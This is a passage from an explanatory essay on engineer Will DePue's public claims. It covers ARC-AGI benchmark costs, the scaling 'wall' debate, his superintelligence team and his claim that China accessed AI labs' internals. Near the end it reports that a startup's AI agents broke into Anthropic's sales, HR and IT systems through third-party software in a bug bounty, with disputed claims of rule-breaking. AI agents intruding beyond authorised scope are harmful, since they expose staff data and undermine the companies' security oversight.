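| Early o3, 1,024 attempts (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Released o3, medium (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Chen's competition entry (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | at most $0.42 |

Chen's system is a weaker test of DePue's argument than GPT-5.2 Pro because it was built for these puzzles, and DePue was talking about general models. It's also not clear that cheap solutions needed the expensive one to come first. Competition teams had worked under tight budgets all along, and when o3 was announced, a large combination of their low-cost entries could already score 81% on a private set of the original puzzles. Efficiency did improve afterward, but part of the improvement came from people who had been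 working on it from the start.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, launched in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that more reasoning made the whole run cheaper. Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the maximum, which cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000, still far beyond a competition budget.

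ARC-AGI no longer gives sceptics the evidence it did in 2024. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the reasoning-preserving software, according to Faisal. On the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

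### A bet on superintelligence

In October 2025 DePue announced that he was back at OpenAI "after a long break". He was starting a team with Troy and Eric Luhman, colleagues from Sora who had led the work on Sora 2's audio. Telecomlive's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model* quotes his post on X, which described the project as "an incredibly high-risk bet" with a "small, but significant" chance of leading to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. On his website he describes the chance as "very small, but significant".

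Business Insider covered the announcement. *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team*, Briefly's short summary of that report, adds that DePue's LinkedIn profile showed he had rejoined the company, and that he wanted to keep the team small but was open to "high-slope" researchers and engineers, meaning people who improve quickly. The summary also mentions his browser-based GPT, the computer in Figma and the Alexandria Index, which all date from before he first joined OpenAI. His break from the company probably lasted only months, since he was still in post-training in April 2025 and says he worked on GPT-5, which came out in August.

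Very little is known about what the team did. The closest thing to a description is DePue's phrase "pretraining moonshots". This suggests the team was betting on a new approach to pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model gets most of its knowledge, rather than on the post-training he had been doing. It is unclear from this phrase what they would have changed, or why that might lead to superintelligence when ordinary pretraining had not.

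His website gives no result. That isn't much evidence against the idea, because he had said from the start that it would probably fail. But he never said what would count as progress, and a "very small, but significant" chance could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

### Leaving OpenAI

DePue left OpenAI in 2026, within about eight months of announcing the team. His X profile described him as "ex-OpenAI" by 8 June. He says he spent "nearly 3 years" there, which seems to include the 2025 break and also suggests that he left in the spring or the first days of June.

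In his departure note, DePue wrote that it had been "a wild ride" and that he wanted to take a long break, travel and explore many different things. He offered to give talks, meet people and advise on projects. He gave no reason for leaving and didn't mention the closure of Sora or Peebles's departure that spring. He also didn't say whether the team with the Luhmans would continue without him.

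## Public statements on X

DePue's X account, @willdepue, had about 66,000 followers in June 2026, including Sam Altman and Andrej Karpathy, whose lectures had helped DePue write WebGPT. He mixes jokes, technical comment and deliberate provocation, sometimes in a single post, so it isn't always clear how literally to take him.

He has also found ideas and collaborators on X. The Figma computer began when he saw Figma's new features while scrolling through Twitter, as the site was then called. He announced his superintelligence project there in October 2025. His audience is large enough that a one-line post can get an answer from the head of OpenAI.

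### The wall

That happened in mid-November 2024, when DePue was working at OpenAI and the press was widely reporting that scaling had stalled. Scaling means improving language models by training larger ones, on more data and with more computation. *AI #90: The Wall* (Mowshowitz, 2024), an edition of a newsletter on AI, collected the reports. Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was disappointing, especially at coding, and that Anthropic had held back Claude Opus 3.5 because it wasn't enough of an improvement for what it cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then had his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

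Altman responded by posting "there is no wall", which Saroj's *There Is No Wall. Or Is There?* dates to 14 November. DePue's response was that scaling had indeed hit a wall, "and that wall is 100% evaluation saturation". Altman told him he was "an underrated tweeter".

The post is a joke, but it makes the factual claim that models were still getting better and the tests were saturated. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly register further improvement. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. Going from 40% wrong to 20% wrong adds 20 points to the score, but going from 4% to 2% adds only two, which looks like a plateau on a chart.

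Some tests had, but models still had plenty of room to improve on others. Mowshowitz also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on a new test built with 60 mathematicians, on which models at the time scored 2%. Someone named David asked about ARC-AGI, on which GPT-4o had done badly. So "100%" was wrong as a measurement, though DePue probably didn't mean it as one.

David's example, the ARC-AGI puzzles, was an awkward one for the sceptics because, by DePue's account, he had started pushing to train OpenAI's models on them about a month earlier. Altman replied by asking David whether he believed "in your heart" that OpenAI had solved ARC-AGI. That looks like a hint, and ARC Prize published o3's high scores in December. DePue may have posted with more confidence than the public evidence justified because he had seen unpublished results.

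A better objection than David's is that saturated tests can hide progress from outsiders who see only the scores, but Bloomberg's sources were describing disappointment inside the companies, where people could use the models. Models could also still improve at coding. And if Anthropic held back a finished model because it wasn't worth the cost, that was a judgement about the product, which a better test might not have changed.

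DePue's optimism was normal at OpenAI. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said that Altman's bullish statements matched the median view of the company's researchers. Mowshowitz thought people at the leading labs believed their own hype, but was unsure how much of it to believe himself.

Much of the argument was about what people meant by scaling. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Scaling realities* that scaling still worked technically, but that ordinary users were noticing less improvement and that OpenAI and others had oversold what was coming. After o3's results, Clark wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense" (quoted in Willison, 2024), because larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But developers could now also scale the computation a model uses while answering, and he thought progress had, if anything, sped up. Mowshowitz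 had already written in *AI #94: Not Now, Google* (2024) that capabilities were not hitting a wall.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wasn't persuaded. In February 2025, he pointed out in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that GPT-5 still hadn't appeared, although OpenAI had every reason to build it and billions of dollars to spend. GPT-5's release that August removed his main piece of evidence but didn't refute his argument about *pure* scaling, since GPT-5 also had a thinking mode.

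DePue was right that models would keep improving. They quickly reached high scores on new tests, including ARC-AGI and its harder successor. But these results don't show that he was right about the cause of the apparent wall. The o3 result came from reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation per puzzle, so it is weak evidence about whether larger pre-training runs were still improving models as much as before, which the reports had questioned.

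### AGI and the pace of progress

DePue has been less specific about AGI. The forecast he attached to his superintelligence project has no number or deadline, so it can't be tested. On his website, he puts "AGI" in quotation marks when he mentions the ARC-AGI threshold, so he apparently didn't think that passing it amounted to AGI.

DePue defended o3's cost by saying that a laptop could match GPT-3 and GPT-4 two years after their release. The trend he described is real, and the timing is about right for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that it claimed was as good as its earlier 405-billion-parameter model, a rival to GPT-4. Stored at four bits per parameter, Llama 3.3 takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop. For GPT-3 the wait was closer to three years, until Meta released its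 first LLaMA models in early 2023.

### Risk and regulation

DePue's views on the dangers of AI are much harder to determine. He writes on his website that he is "just trying to have a net-positive effect on the world", but his remarks there on safety are mostly about sycophancy, and he doesn't discuss whether people could lose control of a very capable system. Press quotes from the announcement of a project aimed at superintelligence don't show whether he would consider success dangerous either.

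He doesn't give a view on regulation on his website either. He may well have posted about both subjects, but jokes and career choices are a poor basis for guessing his position. The closest he comes to a public warning is about security, specifically theft by a foreign state.

### The claim about China

On 19 June 2026, shortly after leaving OpenAI, DePue wrote that there was "no question, none at all" that China had full access to the internal code, chat and documents of OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited his conversations with security researchers and his own experience of OpenAI's security. He added that model designs had probably not been stolen yet.

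DePue's experience gives his claim some weight. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and would have known how easily an employee could open documents unrelated to their work, or how many outside programs were connected to the company's systems. But he worked on models rather than network security, and he had never worked at Anthropic, so he was relying on what other people had told him for the half of the claim about that company.

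A reasonable argument supports the post. The leading AI companies hold secrets worth billions of dollars, China's intelligence services are skilled and patient, and fast-growing companies tend to have gaps in their security. Good spies leave few traces, so the lack of a public scandal doesn't prove that nobody got in.

All of this makes a break-in plausible, perhaps even likely, but it doesn't show that one occurred. If spies leave no traces, we'd expect to see no evidence whether or not they are there, so the absence of evidence neither supports DePue's certainty nor refutes him. Conversations and a general impression of weak security aren't enough to support his claim; he would need something like records of an intrusion, an official finding, or internal documents turning up where they shouldn't be.

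His remark about model designs is also hard to reconcile with the rest. A company keeps most of its designs in its internal code and documents, so if China had *full* access to these, it would already have the designs or could take them whenever it liked. Perhaps DePue meant that China could get in but hadn't yet copied the most valuable material, which is a more believable but weaker claim.

Four months later, *The Washington Post* reported on a case that seemed to bear him out. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Its founders had worked for DOGE, the government cost-cutting body, a connection that Tangermann (2026) highlights in the headline *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says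 Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s report. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to other suppliers' commercial programs, which Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Its AI agents got in through flaws in those programs within 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, as *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports.

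| | DePue's claim (June 2026) | Cathedral's test (reported October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | China | A US startup in a bug bounty programme |
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Chat | Full access | Slack conversations, some about advanced models |
| Documents | Full access | Meeting records, salaries and job-offer details |
| Code | Full access | No AI system code or model weights, according to Anthropic |

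The test makes part of DePue's claim more believable. If a startup's agents could read staff conversations about advanced models after less than a day, a well-funded state could plausibly do the same. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post* and thought the problem was significant. He said outside software is a difficult risk for every company, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

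It doesn't help with the rest. Nothing in the test concerns OpenAI, and Anthropic says it has found no sign that anyone besides Cathedral used the flaws. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. This makes it somewhat less likely that an intruder read everything for months, though a state agency would probably try harder than a bounty hunter to stay hidden.

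Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and in its draft it called the findings a wake-up call for American business. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Only Anthropic has said whether the agents came near the code for its models, which is the question that matters most for DePue's claim.

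Distillation often comes up in arguments about China and American AI, but it is a separate issue. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the first model's abilities, but it requires only a way to query the model, such as an ordinary account. The developer never sees the model's code, its weights or the company's internal messages. Even proof that a Chinese company had distilled ChatGPT or Claude would therefore not be evidence for what DePue wrote in June.
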